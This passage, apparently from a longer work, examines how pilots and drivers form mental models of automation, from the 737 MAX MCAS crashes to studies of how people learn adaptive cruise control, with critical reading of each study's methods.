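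These problems continued after the first computerised cockpits. The journalist Learmount reported that a review by the US regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), found in 1996 that pilots too often had a limited understanding of what their automation could do and how it behaved. A Flight Safety Foundation article (2008) quoted a joint FAA and industry working group as saying that incident reports still showed crews having difficulty with these systems, despite improvements in design and training.

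### The 737 MAX: a function the manuals left out

Pilots of the 737-300 had training on their system and hundreds of hours with it, but pilots of the Boeing 737 MAX, a later version of the aircraft, had received no briefing on one of its functions and had never knowingly encountered it. A Lion Air MAX crashed into the Java Sea on 29 October 2018, killing all 189 people on board, and an Ethiopian Airlines MAX crashed on 10 March 2019, killing 157. On both flights, a false sensor reading caused the function to push the nose down repeatedly.

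According to the NTSB's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019), a report by the US accident investigators, the MAX's engines are larger than those of earlier 737s and tend to push the nose up further when it is already high. Boeing added the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) to counter this by moving the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail. MCAS operated only when the pilots were flying by hand with the wing flaps retracted. It relied on one sensor of the *angle of attack*, the angle at which the wing meets the air. Pilots could stop it with the trim switches on their control wheels, which also move the stabiliser. But if the sensor reading was still too high five seconds after they released the switches, MCAS started again.

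KNKT's *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (2019) describes why pilots did not know about MCAS. In 2016, Boeing proposed leaving it out of the flight crew manual and the table of differences between the MAX and earlier 737s, and the FAA agreed. Boeing reasoned that MCAS ran in the background, that crews would not encounter it in normal flying, and that if it failed, they could use the existing procedure for a *runaway stabiliser*, one that keeps moving when the pilots don't want it to. The conversion training did not review that procedure. Boeing designed MCAS partly to make the MAX handle so much like its predecessor that pilots could switch to it without simulator training.

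Pilots who came from earlier 737s therefore had a mental model that was wrong in places. They would expect pulling back on the control column to interrupt any electric nose-down movement of the stabiliser, but this did not interrupt MCAS. They might also expect a message if the two angle-of-attack sensors disagreed. On the MAX, a software error had left this message out unless the airline had bought an optional indicator, and Lion Air had not. They knew a runaway stabiliser as one that moves continuously, whereas MCAS moved it for up to ten seconds, stopped when the pilots used their switches, and then started again.

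The Lion Air aircraft had a sensor that read about 21 degrees too high. Just after take-off, the captain's control column began to shake, which warns of a stall, and messages appeared because the speed and altitude readings on the two sides disagreed. MCAS started only after the crew had retracted the flaps. Its cues were a dropping nose, a control column that grew heavy, and a turning wheel that shows the stabiliser moving. KNKT thought the noise of the shaking column might have drowned out the sound of the wheel.

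A different crew, who also knew nothing of MCAS, had flown the same aircraft with the same fault the night before and landed safely. The captain noticed that the stabiliser was moving on its own, treated it as a runaway and switched off the electric trim. When he later switched it back on, the trouble returned almost at once, which supported his diagnosis, and he switched it off again. But the crew had taken about three minutes and 40 seconds and 12 activations to find the solution, with a third pilot in the cockpit to help. The captain blamed the speed trim system, a familiar function that also moves the stabiliser, so his action was right but his explanation was incomplete. His entry in the maintenance log, the only warning that could have reached the next crew, did not mention the moving stabiliser or the switches.

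The next captain countered MCAS with his trim switches more than 20 times. He then handed control to the first officer without saying that the aircraft needed constant trimming. The first officer trimmed too little, and the force needed on the column rose to 103 pounds (46 kg) as the aircraft descended.

Boeing had assumed that pilots would respond correctly within three seconds. In its simulator tests, the stabiliser moved as MCAS would have moved it, and the pilots faced only the turning wheel, the heavy column and the dropping nose. The tests left out the shaking column and the warning messages that a faulty sensor also causes, so they did not show whether pilots could pick out the MCAS cues from among several others, as the Lion Air crews had to. The NTSB concluded that Boeing had not properly considered how so many alerts at once could affect pilots' responses.

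The crew's ignorance of MCAS was only one cause of the Lion Air crash. AVweb's *Lion Air* (2019) describes a chain of nine findings, which also included faulty design, poor maintenance and weak crew performance. According to KNKT, a repair shop had most likely miscalibrated the sensor, the two pilots coordinated badly, and the first officer did not know an emergency checklist he should have memorised. The investigators believed that knowing about MCAS would have improved the crew's chances.

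### What training can and cannot repair

On 7 November 2018, nine days after the Lion Air crash, the FAA ordered a change to the MAX flight manual. The new text described what pilots might see and feel if an angle-of-attack sensor was wrong, and told them to switch off the electric trim and leave it off. This written briefing existed when the Ethiopian crew flew. They discussed the trim switches soon after MCAS activated for the second time, and the flight data suggest that they used them, much sooner than the first Lion Air crew had. By then the stabiliser was pushing the nose down, and they had to keep pulling on the column. According to KNKT's summary of the Ethiopian investigators' early findings, the crew reported that trimming by hand did not work. About half a minute before the crash, the electric trim was apparently on again, and MCAS pushed the nose down once more.

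The NTSB does not say how well these pilots knew the new text, so we cannot tell from the crash how much the briefing helped. The crash does show that the right action may not be enough if it comes late or if the crew cannot complete the rest of the procedure. When the FAA allowed the MAX to fly again in November 2020, it required pilots to train for it in a simulator.

A simulator can supply rare situations that ordinary flights do not. Sarter and Woods recommended that training continue after pilots start flying an aircraft, so that they can try out unfamiliar modes safely and find out what caused the surprises they have had. In the training sessions Sarter and Woods observed, some pilots could describe what the automatic throttle does in a normal take-off but could not apply this knowledge to an aborted one. Training can also go out of date. The airline in the survey was using three versions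 of the flight management software at once, and 54 reports concerned entries the computer rejected because the correct format depended on the version.

Training cannot tell a pilot the present state of the system, which Rouse and Morris argued an operator needs to know as well as the rule. A pilot who knows that MCAS responds to a high angle of attack must still find out whether the reading is false. The Lion Air pilots had to work this out from a shaking column and conflicting speeds while struggling to hold the nose up. If they had known the rule, they could have interpreted those signs more easily, but they would still have had no display showing that the sensors disagreed. The NTSB asked the FAA to develop standards for displays that make clear which failure and which action should take priority.

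In a simpler example from the simulated flight to San Francisco, the experimenters cut off the radio signal that guides the aircraft down to the runway during the approach. The only sign on the pilots' main display was that the steering bars and the indicator for that signal disappeared. A warning flag also appeared on a small standby instrument. About half the pilots could say what would happen to the aircraft after such a failure. Some took several minutes to notice the failure, although they were looking straight at the display.

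## Learning adaptive cruise control by driving with it

Drivers get far less training on their cars' automation than pilots do on theirs. *Change in Mental Models of ADAS* (Pradhan, Roberts and colleagues, 2023), a report on advanced driver assistance systems (ADAS), cites a 2008 survey in which only about 28% of some 370 users knew what their system could do and what its limits were. It also cites a 2002 study in which 40% of drivers had not read their owner's manual and the other 60% had read only part of it. So most people learn adaptive cruise control (ACC) by driving with it. Three studies followed new users as they learned this way, two in simulators and one on the road.

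### How the system works and where it fails

A sensor at the front of the car, usually a radar and often a camera as well, measures the distance to the vehicle ahead and how fast that distance is changing. While the lane is clear, the system holds the speed the driver set. When it detects a slower vehicle, it eases off or brakes until the car is following at the distance the driver chose. When that vehicle leaves the lane, the car speeds up again. ACC controls only speed, so the driver still has to steer and deal with anything the sensor misses.

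Adaptive cruise control has a well-known weakness with stationary objects. Radar detects signs, bridges and parked cars as well as traffic, and a car that braked for all of them would stop too often to be usable. Many systems therefore ignore objects that have not moved since the radar first detected them. They can follow a car as it slows to a halt, but may not brake for one that had already stopped when it came into range.

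The sensor covers a fairly narrow beam ahead, so in a sharp curve the vehicle in front can slip out of the beam, and the car may accelerate as if the lane were empty. It may also brake for a vehicle in the next lane. The sensor can also miss motorcycles, which are narrow, reflect little of the radar signal and often ride near the edge of the lane. Heavy rain, snow and dirt can weaken or block the sensors. Fog affects cameras much more than radar, but it stops the driver from seeing what the radar has missed, which may be why Land Rover warns against using its radar-based system in fog.

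These limits can combine with normal behaviour. In one of Pradhan and colleagues' simulator scenarios, the driver is following a car that suddenly changes lanes to pass a stopped truck. ACC no longer has a moving vehicle to follow, so it may speed up towards the truck. A driver who has watched the car accelerate into an empty lane many times has had no reason to see this as a danger.

The ship aid's errors had no cue that operators could have learned. Drivers can see a bend, a motorcycle or a truck with its hazard lights on, so they should be able to learn from experience when ACC will fail, if they encounter such situations.

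### Three descriptions of the same system

Matthias Beggiato and Josef Krems of Chemnitz University of Technology studied what happens when drivers start out with the wrong idea of ACC. For an experiment published in 2013, they selected 51 people from 396 applicants and formed three matched groups of 17. The first group read a correct description of the system, including its problems. The second read an idealised description that left the problems out, and the third read a description with extra problems that never occurred. Everyone then drove the same 56 km of motorway in a simulator, with the same ACC, three times within six weeks.

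Beggiato's dissertation, *Changes in motivational and higher level cognitive processes*, reports that after the misinformed drivers had used ACC, their questionnaire answers about it were closer to those of the correctly informed group. Drivers who had read the idealised description learned about the failures by experiencing them, and drivers who had read about invented problems gradually stopped believing in those problems. Driving 168 km on a route where everyone met the same failures partly corrected both kinds of mistake.

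The drivers who had read the idealised description started out with slightly more trust in the system than the others, but their trust fell steadily over the three drives and did not recover. Trust rose steadily among the correctly informed drivers, who met the same failures. It also rose among those who had read about invented problems, though from a lower starting point. Ratings of the system's acceptability followed the same pattern.

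Drivers who had expected a system without faults were right to lose some trust in it. But the correctly informed drivers knew about the same faults and trusted the system more after each drive, so knowing about the faults does not by itself explain the other drivers' loss of trust. Beggiato concluded that failures need not damage trust if drivers know about them beforehand. Drivers who feel misled may stop using the system.

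Beggiato and Krems also measured what drivers expected while driving. Throughout each drive, participants worked on a visual task unrelated to driving. A driver who expects trouble should look at the road more and complete less of the task. The correctly informed drivers slowed down on the task in situations where ACC might fail, even on the first drive. The drivers given the idealised description did so only after they had experienced the failure once.

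This is good evidence that one encounter can teach a driver to be careful, because it comes from the drivers' behaviour as well as their answers to questions. It is weaker evidence that they learned a general cue, because the route was the same each time and some of them may have remembered the place where the system failed rather than the kind of situation. The first encounter caught them unprepared and was harmless only because they were in a simulator.

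The group that read about invented problems became less watchful by the second drive, which was reasonable because the problems didn't exist. But a driver who has read a true warning about a rare condition may also drive for hours without meeting it. If uneventful driving weakens the effect of false warnings, it is likely to weaken the effect of true ones too.

### Ten drives on the same road

*Learning and development of trust, acceptance and the mental model of ACC* (Beggiato, Pereira and colleagues, 2015) found this kind of fading on real roads. Fifteen drivers who had never used ACC drove a test car along the same route ten times within two months. They all first read the ACC section of the owner's manual, so they began with an accurate account of the system's limits.

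Most of the learning took place on the first drive. Learning, trust and acceptance all levelled off after the fifth, when the drivers had covered 185 km in about three and a half hours. Beggiato and colleagues found that the changes followed the *power law of learning*, a pattern common to many skills. In its usual form, it describes how the time a task takes falls with practice:

time on attempt n = time on first attempt × n^(−b)

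The exponent b sets how fast a person improves. If b is 0.5 (an illustrative value) and the first attempt takes 100 seconds, the second takes 71, the fifth 45 and the tenth 32. That saves 29 seconds between the first and second attempts, but only 13 between the fifth and the tenth. Measures that increase with practice, such as trust, follow an upside-down version of this curve, rising quickly at first and then more slowly. A power law never goes completely flat, so the fifth drive is better understood as the point after which the gains became small. Small gains are also hard to detect with only 15 drivers.

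The driver in the opening example has already passed that point, after seven faultless mornings on the motorway. If that driver is like the people in this study, their trust in the system will be near its maximum when the fog comes.

Trust also grows when a system never fails and people have no chance to learn when it might. Kazi, Stanton and colleagues had 15 drivers use ACC in a simulator over ten days. The system was 100%, 50% or 0% reliable, depending on the group, and trust rose over time in the group whose system always worked.

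In the road study, drivers' trust stayed high through the last five drives, but system limits they had read about in the manual and never experienced on the road tended to disappear from their mental models. Anyone who looked only at the trust ratings, or asked the drivers whether they felt they had learned the system, could easily have missed this loss.

Drivers may not experience one of ACC's limits for two reasons, which call for different remedies. Some may use ACC in the rain and find that it copes, so they reasonably give less weight to the warning about rain, as the delta rule predicts. Others may never encounter rain, and they are more likely to have forgotten the warning.

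Beggiato and colleagues recommended reminding drivers of the limits from time to time, for example through a tutoring system in the car, though their study did not test reminders. Reminders should help drivers remember the limits. They may do less for a driver whose system has kept working through several showers, unless they also explain how heavy rain has to be before the system fails. The study also had no group that skipped the manual, so it is unclear how much of the fast early learning depended on reading it.

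### Adding rare edge cases

If people forget the limits they never encounter, one answer is to expose them to more. Pradhan and colleagues tried this at the University of Massachusetts Amherst with 16 drivers aged 21 to 54, none of whom was more than slightly familiar with ACC. The drivers read a short overview of its functions, practised for up to five minutes in a simulator and then took a longer drive. They came back for three more drives, about a week apart.

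Each drive contained five scripted situations. Three were routine edge cases that all 16 drivers met, such as slow traffic, fog, a merging lane or a motorcyclist cutting in. For the eight drivers in the *routine group*, the other two were irrelevant to ACC, such as passing a bridge or a parked police car. For the eight in the *rare-case group*, the other two were rare edge cases, such as a car straddling two lanes, a cement truck, a sharp curve or the stopped truck described above. The researchers had no crash data on how often each situation occurs, so they used their own judgement to decide which were rare.

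After each drive, the participants rated 54 statements about ACC, some true and some false. They marked how far they agreed on a ten-point scale and whether their confidence was low, medium or high. The score for each statement was:

score = agreement × confidence

The researchers converted agreement to a scale from −5 to 5, with positive values for answers that leaned the right way. They multiplied this value by the driver's confidence, which counted as 1, 2 or 3 if the answer was right, but as 1, 2 or 6 if it was wrong. For example, a driver who strongly and confidently disagreed with the false statement that ACC can steer the vehicle automatically earned 15 points, while one who strongly and confidently agreed lost 30. The overall score was the average over all 54 statements.

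| | Routine group | Rare-case group |
|---|---|---|
| Edge cases per drive | 3 | 5 |
| Edge cases over four drives | 12 | 20 |
| Average knowledge score | 5.8 | 8.1 |
| Average trust in ACC | 4.7 | 3.6 |
| Average rating of mental demand | 1.9 | 3.5 |
| Switched ACC off in routine edge cases | 25.8% | 15.6% |
| Switched ACC off in rare edge cases | – | 20.3% |

Both groups' knowledge scores rose over the four sessions, but the rare-case group stayed ahead throughout. The routine group took until its fourth session to reach the level the rare-case group had shown after its first. Pradhan and colleagues suggest that encountering both kinds of edge case may help new users learn faster.

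The difference between 5.8 and 8.1 is hard to picture because the scale runs from −30 to 15. A driver who answered all 54 statements with the strongest possible agreement or disagreement and high confidence would score 5.8 with 43 right answers and 8.3 with 46. For such a driver, the gap between the groups is about three more right answers.

The score also depends heavily on confidence. Someone who gives the strongest correct answer to all 54 statements, but with low confidence, scores only 5, less than the driver with 11 confident mistakes. The rare-case group may therefore have scored higher partly because its members were surer of what they knew. Many of the statements also had little to do with failures; they covered, for example, the buttons on the steering wheel and whether a driver can safely text while ACC is on. So the average does not show how much the drivers learned about sharp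 curves or stopped trucks.

### Testing the three-session head start

If drivers learn no more from four sessions of ordinary edge cases than from one session that also includes rare ones, training could be much shorter.

Pradhan and colleagues note that the rare-case group met more edge cases per drive as well as rarer ones, so either could explain its lead. There is some reason to think that quantity was not the whole explanation. The rare-case group had met five edge cases by the end of its first drive, and the routine group had met six by the end of its second. If only the number mattered, the routine group should have matched the rare-case group's first-session score after about two drives, but it took four drives and 12 edge cases.

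But the groups may also have differed before the first drive. The drivers took the knowledge test after each drive but not before the first, so there is no baseline score. Random assignment evens out such differences in large groups, but with eight people per group, two or three better-informed drivers could have given one group an early lead.

The scores over time do not rule out a difference between the groups that existed from the beginning. The gap was there after the first session, and the researchers found no significant difference in how fast the groups improved after that. If the rare-case group had learned something extra from each new edge case that the other group never saw, the gap should have widened, although a study this small could easily have missed a modest widening. The scores would rise roughly in parallel whether the gap existed from the beginning or came from the first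 two rare edge cases.

The size of the gap is also uncertain. Each driver contributed four scores, which carry less information than single scores from four people. A rough calculation from the published averages and standard deviations, counting each driver only once, puts the true gap somewhere between 0.2 and 4.4 points. The rare-case group probably did know more, but 16 drivers are too few to support a claim as precise as "three sessions ahead".

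The extra knowledge did not show in the way they drove either. After drivers switched ACC off, Pradhan and colleagues measured how much their speed and lane position varied and how hard they accelerated, braked or swerved. They found no significant differences between the groups or between early and late sessions. They suggest these measures may have been too crude to pick up differences in knowledge. Such measures also mostly reflect driving skill, not knowledge of when the system will fail.

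The decision to switch ACC off is a better test of the mental model, and the rare-case group did not outperform the routine group on it. The rare-case group switched ACC off less often in routine edge cases, and even in rare ones left it on about four times out of five. Pradhan and colleagues could not say why. Perhaps fog and slow traffic seemed mild to people who had just met a swerving car. Some drivers may also have left ACC on while getting ready to brake, a sensible response that the figures do not capture.

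The lower trust in the rare-case group is just as hard to judge. Its members met an edge case in all five situations of every drive, so wariness was appropriate in the simulator. The same level of trust might be too low on an ordinary commute, where edge cases are much rarer. The drivers had also received an overview of what ACC does, but no list of the edge cases they would meet. Pradhan and colleagues compare this result to Beggiato and Krems's earlier finding that unexpected failures reduce trust. Drivers given such a list might have ended up with the same knowledge and more trust, but the experiment had no group that received one.

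### Amount and variety of exposure

A larger simulator project gives better evidence on whether adaptation depends on how much people drive or on what happens while they drive. In *Driver Adaptation to Partially Automated Driving in Urban Environments*, Nkusi, Schneider and colleagues (2026) had 45 people take five 25-minute drives through a city, a day or two apart. The automation controlled both steering and speed, but the driver still had to monitor it. In one study, the system never reached its limits during the repeated drives. In the other, it sometimes reached a limit and signalled the driver to take over four seconds before it switched off.

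Drivers in the two studies drove the same amount but adapted differently. Nkusi and colleagues concluded that adaptation depends heavily on events, and that meeting the system's limits calibrated drivers' trust, kept them watching the road and improved the way they intervened. This comparison between separate studies is less secure than one between groups in a single experiment. The limits also came with a warning, whereas an ACC system that has failed to detect a stopped truck gives none. Nkusi and colleagues also made the automation fail without warning, and described the number of critical responses as alarming.

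Outside the laboratory, how long a driver has had a car is an even poorer measure of their experience with the system. Novakazi, Orlovska and colleagues (2020), in *Stepping over the Threshold*, recorded the use of ACC and a steering assistant in 132 Volvos over seven months. Ten of the drivers activated these functions no more than four times in that period. The researchers also interviewed 12 drivers from the fleet, all Volvo employees, and concluded that drivers' views of the system change as they meet different situations, not just as time passes. Some drivers have to get past a bad experience before they will use it more, and those who give up at that point stop learning about it.

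For these reasons, Walker, Forster and colleagues (2023), in *Trust in automated vehicles*, propose measuring experience by the number of distinct situations in which a driver has been able to see how the system behaves. By that measure, someone who has driven through the same wide motorway curve a hundred times is still a beginner. Deciding what counts as a distinct situation is difficult. A gentle bend and a sharp one are different for the sensor, but a driver may not recognise the difference until the system has failed in one of them.

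Most people become comfortable with adaptive cruise control after a few hours of driving, and repeated drives can correct their mistaken beliefs about how it handles situations they encounter often. More hours on the same road add little, and drivers can forget the limits they don't encounter. Driving in varied situations seems to be the better way to learn where the system fails, but the direct evidence that it improves drivers' knowledge comes from only 16 people.

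A fairer test would measure what drivers knew before they began, then give two groups the same number of edge cases, repeating a few for one group and varying them for the other. It would also need to retest the drivers months later. Pradhan and colleagues gave their last knowledge test straight after the last drive, so it is not clear whether a driver who has encountered a stopped truck once in a simulator will remember it any longer than one who has read about it in a manual.

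## Six months of ownership compared with a short briefing

Most owners learn ACC by trial and error over months, in their own cars and in varied weather, which a few simulator drives cannot reproduce. Carney, Gaspar and colleagues (2022), in *An Examination of How Longer-Term Exposure and User Experiences Affect Drivers' Mental Models*, followed 39 drivers for six months. All had bought their first car with ACC within the previous six weeks. They took the same test at the start and after 2, 4, 8, 16 and 24 weeks, though two dropped out.

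The test had 20 true/false statements and three drawings of traffic scenes. Eight statements were about what ACC does, for example that it adjusts the car's speed to match faster vehicles ahead (false). The other 12 were about its limits, for example that it may not correctly detect a stopped vehicle in the lane (true). For each drawing, owners wrote what their ACC might do and why. In one, the owner's car follows car A into a curve while car B is in the next lane. Owners got credit for writing that ACC might react to car B, which is now straight ahead, or that it might lose track of car A and then slow down or speed up. All three drawings involved a limit, so the test had 8 questions on functions and 15 on limits.

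| Week | Functions (% correct) | Limits (% correct) | All questions (% correct) | Confidence (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 89.5 | 57.5 | 68.6 | 70.6 |
| 2 | 88.5 | 60.0 | 69.9 | 72.6 |
| 4 | 90.2 | 64.5 | 73.7 | 79.4 |
| 8 | 87.5 | 65.6 | 73.2 | 80.2 |
| 16 | 86.8 | 64.3 | 70.6 | 82.5 |
| 24 | 87.8 | 65.9 | 74.9 | 84.1 |

Owners knew from the start what ACC does and showed no measurable improvement afterwards. Their knowledge of its limits rose by 8.4 percentage points, or just over one more question out of 15. A change at least that large would turn up by chance about 7 times in 100 if they had learned nothing. After six months, the average owner got about five of the 15 questions wrong, compared with about nine for someone who guessed on every true/false statement and left the drawings blank.

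Most of the gain came in the first four weeks, much as in Beggiato and colleagues' road study, where learning levelled off after five drives. Owners' confidence kept rising after the fourth week. They rated how sure they were of each answer on a four-point scale, and by the end their average rating had risen about 14 percentage points, more than twice the rise in their overall score.

### Owners who were sure and wrong

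Carney and colleagues used the final scores and confidence ratings to sort the 37 owners into four groups.

| Group | Owners | Final score (%) | Change since week 1 | Final confidence (%) | Change since week 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong, confident | 10 | 90.5 | +15.2 | 93.6 | +19.2 |
| Strong, unconfident | 8 | 87.5 | +25.0 | 75.0 | +2.8 |
| Weak, confident | 12 | 67.0 | −3.6 | 89.8 | +18.5 |
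| Weak, unconfident | 7 | 51.6 | −11.2 | 71.1 | +8.9 |

The largest group, with 12 owners, was the most worrying. They started at about 71%, ahead of the eight who ended up strong but unconfident. Six months later, the 12 knew slightly less than at the start, yet their confidence had grown almost as much as that of the best-informed owners.

The falling scores in the weak groups call for some caution because Carney and colleagues sorted people by their last test. Anyone who guessed badly that day was more likely to land in a weak group and appear to have got worse, while lucky guessers were more likely to land in a strong group and appear to have improved. Some of the contrast between the groups would therefore appear even if nobody's knowledge had changed. The general rise in confidence doesn't depend on the sorting, because it appears in the average for all 37 owners.

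The owners also reported each week how far they had driven with ACC on and whether the car had done anything they did not understand, but Carney and colleagues could not explain why some owners improved and others did not. It would have been useful to know whether the owners who learned most had driven more miles or had encountered more kinds of problems.

### The drivers who had a briefing

To judge the owners' knowledge, Carney and colleagues compared them with two groups from an earlier experiment in the same simulator. Gaspar, Carney and colleagues (2020), in *The Impact of Driver's Mental Models of Advanced Vehicle Technologies on Safety and Performance*, gave 231 people a four-question quiz to form one group with a strong mental model of ACC and one with a weak one. The 60 who got three or four answers right were eligible for the strong group, the 80 who got none or one right were eligible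 for the weak group, and the 91 who got two right were excluded. Each group in the final analysis had 39 drivers.

Both groups then saw a slide presentation. The weak group's slides were mostly bullet points on how to switch ACC on, set the speed and switch it off. The strong group saw diagrams of the controls from the owner's manual, plus descriptions and drawings of how the system behaves in various situations and where it fails. After the slides, both groups took a 20-minute practice drive with a researcher in the car. When people in the weak group asked questions, the researcher told them only how to operate the system. People in the strong group got explanations, for example that the radar picks up only what is directly in front, so it may detect a merging vehicle late.

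Straight after the practice drive, the drivers took a test with the same 15 questions on limits that the owners would later answer. The weak group got 47% right and the strong group 92%. The owners' 66% after six months falls between the two. (The groups' overall scores, 66% and 93%, are harder to compare with the owners' 75%, because Gaspar and colleagues asked 14 further questions about the controls.)

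The owners scored 57.5% on limits at their first test, so they already had more than half of their final lead over the weak group before the six months began. Six months of driving then closed about a quarter of the gap between their first score and the strong group's score.

Drivers in the weak group were about as likely as those in the strong group to say they now knew more about what ACC can and cannot do (36 of 39, compared with 37 of 39).

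### How much of the gap came from the briefing

In a press release announcing the owners' results, the American motoring organisation AAA (2022) quoted David Yang, the director of its research foundation, as saying that adequately trained drivers "are able to effectively use the vehicle technology". The comparison with the strong group is too weak to support that claim.

Gaspar and colleagues chose the strong group for what its members already knew. Of its 39 drivers, 18 had driven a car with ACC before and 11 had owned one, while only three in the weak group had driven one. So nearly half of the group used here to show the effect of instruction also had experience with ACC. The journal version, *Mapping drivers' mental models of adaptive cruise control to performance* (2021), describes the groups as the product of "screening, training, and exposure" together. The full report from 2020 also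 states that the effect of the briefing cannot be separated from differences between the groups that existed before it. The AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety's own summary, *The Impact of Driver's Mental Models of Advanced Vehicle Technologies on Safety and Performance* (2020), omits this caveat and credits the whole gap to "a modest amount of information".

The strong group also had two advantages on the day of the test. Its members had seen the answers within the previous hour or so, while the owners relied on what they had picked up over six months. The questions were also about the one system the strong group had just been shown, but the owners drove cars of different makes. One test item was the statement that ACC can be activated at a standstill. This is true of only some cars, so an owner could lose a point for an answer that was correct for their own car.

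All of this favours the strong group. *Longer-term exposure vs training* (Carney, Gaspar and Horrey, 2022) concludes that six months of ownership did not bring drivers to the level of people who had "a short but extensive introduction". That describes the scores correctly, but the 26-point gap on limits can't be attributed to the briefing, because nobody knows what the strong group would have scored without it.

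### What the drivers did when ACC failed

At the end of the six months, 27 of the owners drove in the simulator. Most of the others missed this session because of pandemic restrictions. Carney and colleagues analysed three situations in which ACC did not react. In two of them, the car ahead changed lanes, revealing a slow motorcycle or a work zone. In the third, the car ahead drifted towards the shoulder until the sensor lost it, and the owner's car sped up. They measured how quickly the driver braked or steered.

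The owners did better here than their test scores suggest. When the car ahead drifted, they reacted about as fast as the strong group and faster than the weak group. At the work zone, their reactions were not clearly distinguishable from either group's. The strong group was clearly faster than the owners only with the motorcycle.

Owners who knew more did not react faster than owners who knew less. Carney and colleagues reasonably attribute this to the small sample. In the earlier experiment, Gaspar and colleagues had found modest correlations, between −0.31 and −0.36, between test scores and the time drivers took to switch ACC off. A study with only 27 drivers would miss a correlation of that size more than half the time. But in two of the three situations the owners' scores and reaction times were almost unrelated, so the small sample may not fully explain the result.

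When Carney and colleagues combined the owners with the two earlier groups, higher scores did correlate with faster reactions in all three situations. This is weaker evidence than it appears that knowing more makes drivers react faster. The strong group had the highest scores, and if it reacted faster because many of its members had used ACC before, the combined data would show this correlation even if knowing more made no difference to anyone's reactions.

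A good score did not prevent every collision. The strong group had three of the eight collisions in the first experiment, and the weak group had five. Two of the strong group's collisions were with the motorcycle, although the group's test had included a statement about motorcycles and most members must have known the answer.

### Three ways to brief a beginner

Random assignment avoids systematic differences in what the groups knew beforehand. In *Assessing the Effectiveness of Driver Training Interventions*, Zhang, Guo and colleagues (2025) recruited 36 middle-aged and older drivers who had never used ACC or lane keeping assist, which steers to keep the car in its lane. They randomly assigned 12 drivers to each of three half-hour sessions.

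The first group read the relevant pages of owner's manuals. The second read a short illustrated briefing on what the systems do, situations in which they fail and when to take over, presented on a tablet. The third group practised in a simulator, where they faced eight such situations and received an explanation of each. Four involved ACC: an off-centre motorcycle, a car cutting in, a car braking hard and a stationary car. The other four involved lane keeping and included fog and faded lane lines.

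Everyone took a quiz before the session, immediately after it, and again within a week, once they had driven on real roads. The table gives scores for a middle-aged woman, calculated from Zhang and colleagues' statistical model. Age and sex made no clear difference.

| | True/false: before | True/false: after | True/false: within a week | Multiple choice: before | Multiple choice: after | Multiple choice: within a week |
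|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Owner's manual | 64% | 92% | 89% | 17% | 66% | 63% |
| Illustrated briefing | 68% | 86% | 89% | 16% | 83% | 76% |
| Simulator practice | 64% | 75% | 81% | 24% | 64% | 66% |

All three groups learned a lot. Zhang and colleagues recommend the illustrated briefing, but its advantage over the manual was statistically significant only on the multiple-choice questions immediately after training, and then only barely. Within a week, the difference was no longer significant. On the true/false questions, the manual group did at least as well as the briefing group and initially gained more than the simulator group.

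The manual worked better than its reputation would suggest, but these drivers had the right pages in front of them and half an hour with nothing else to do. An owner at home has to find those pages and want to read them.

Zhang and colleagues had no untrained group, so some of the improvement may have come from taking the quiz more than once. Pradhan, Hungund and colleagues included a comparison group in an earlier, smaller experiment, *How Does Training Influence Use and Understanding of Advanced Vehicle Technologies* (2022). They randomly assigned 24 novices to read simplified manual text about ACC, to study a diagram of its states and the controls that switch between them, or to read about unrelated warning systems. The average knowledge score across all 24 rose from 54 to 65 out of 100. The rise was statistically significant in both groups that learned about ACC but not in the third.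 However, comparing the groups with one another showed no significant effect of the type of training. With about eight people in each group, the experiment leaves some doubt that learning about ACC raised scores more than reading about something else.

Hungund, Pai and Pradhan (2024) also compared text with diagrams in *Does training improve users' mental models about adaptive cruise control?* Drivers who read the manual's explanations scored as well as those who studied a state diagram, or slightly better. A briefing's content, and whether people read it, may matter more than whether it includes diagrams.

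It still seems unlikely that practice with the quiz explains a rise from 17% to 66%. The owners in Iowa improved by about six points on their whole test in six months. The two tests are not directly comparable, but the difference is large enough to suggest that beginners can learn more about a system's limits from half an hour of reading than from six months of driving.

### Does more frequent use show better understanding?

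For the road test, each driver took a rented car out for about 37 minutes, mostly on highways, with an experimenter on board to help. Cameras recorded how often the driver switched each system on and how long it stayed on. The same model predicts that a middle-aged woman would have activated ACC about 8 times after reading the manual, 9 times after simulator practice and 11 times after the illustrated briefing. She would have activated lane keeping 7 or 8 times after the manual, 8 times after the simulator and 10 or 11 times after the briefing. Only the differences between the briefing and the manual were statistically clear.

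The number of activations alone can't show that drivers were better informed or safer, though Zhang and colleagues take the more frequent use as a sign of both. A driver who leaves ACC on for the whole trip has activated it only once. Another who switches it off before every busy merge and on again afterwards may reach 11 activations, but so may a driver who keeps braking out of nervousness or is just trying out the buttons.

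The duration data weakly favour the briefing. In the manual group, spells of ACC use tended to get longer as the drive went on, which could be a sign of growing reliance. This did not happen in the briefing group. But Zhang and colleagues note that traffic and road conditions may have affected how long the drivers used the systems. To find out whether the briefed drivers understood more, one would have to check whether they switched the system off before the sharp curve or the stopped car and left it on where it works.

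AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety's *Effects of Training Content and Approach on Drivers' Understanding* (2025) describes two simulator experiments, with 60 drivers each, that tested this decision directly. The researchers varied what the training covered and whether drivers learned from videos or in a real car. Every version improved drivers' knowledge, and versions with feedback improved it most. But no version led to significantly better decisions about switching the systems off in situations they could not handle. Since every driver received some training, no version clearly beat the others, but all of them may still have been better than no training.

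In her dissertation at the University of Toronto, Chelsea DeGuzman (2023) argues that driver assistance systems may have too many limits for people to learn and remember. She and her supervisor therefore tried teaching drivers about their own responsibilities while the system is on, instead of concentrating on its limits. In *Drivers don't need to learn all ADAS limitations*, DeGuzman and Donmez (2022) found no difference between the two kinds of training in drivers' knowledge or in how far drivers intended to rely on the systems.

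A later simulator experiment, *Training benefits driver behaviour while using automation with an attention monitoring system* (2024), added a group with no training. When there were no signs of trouble on the road, drivers who had learned about their responsibilities took fewer long glances at a distracting task than the other two groups. DeGuzman and colleagues report that drivers who had learned about the system's limits took over more slowly than untrained drivers. It isn't obvious why, but perhaps they lose time checking whether the situation is one of the limits they learned.

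In the same experiment, training on responsibilities helped more in the situations it had covered, where drivers spent more of their time looking at the cues that something was about to happen. So describing a situation may help people watch for it, as long as they know that watching is their job.

### How long a briefing lasts

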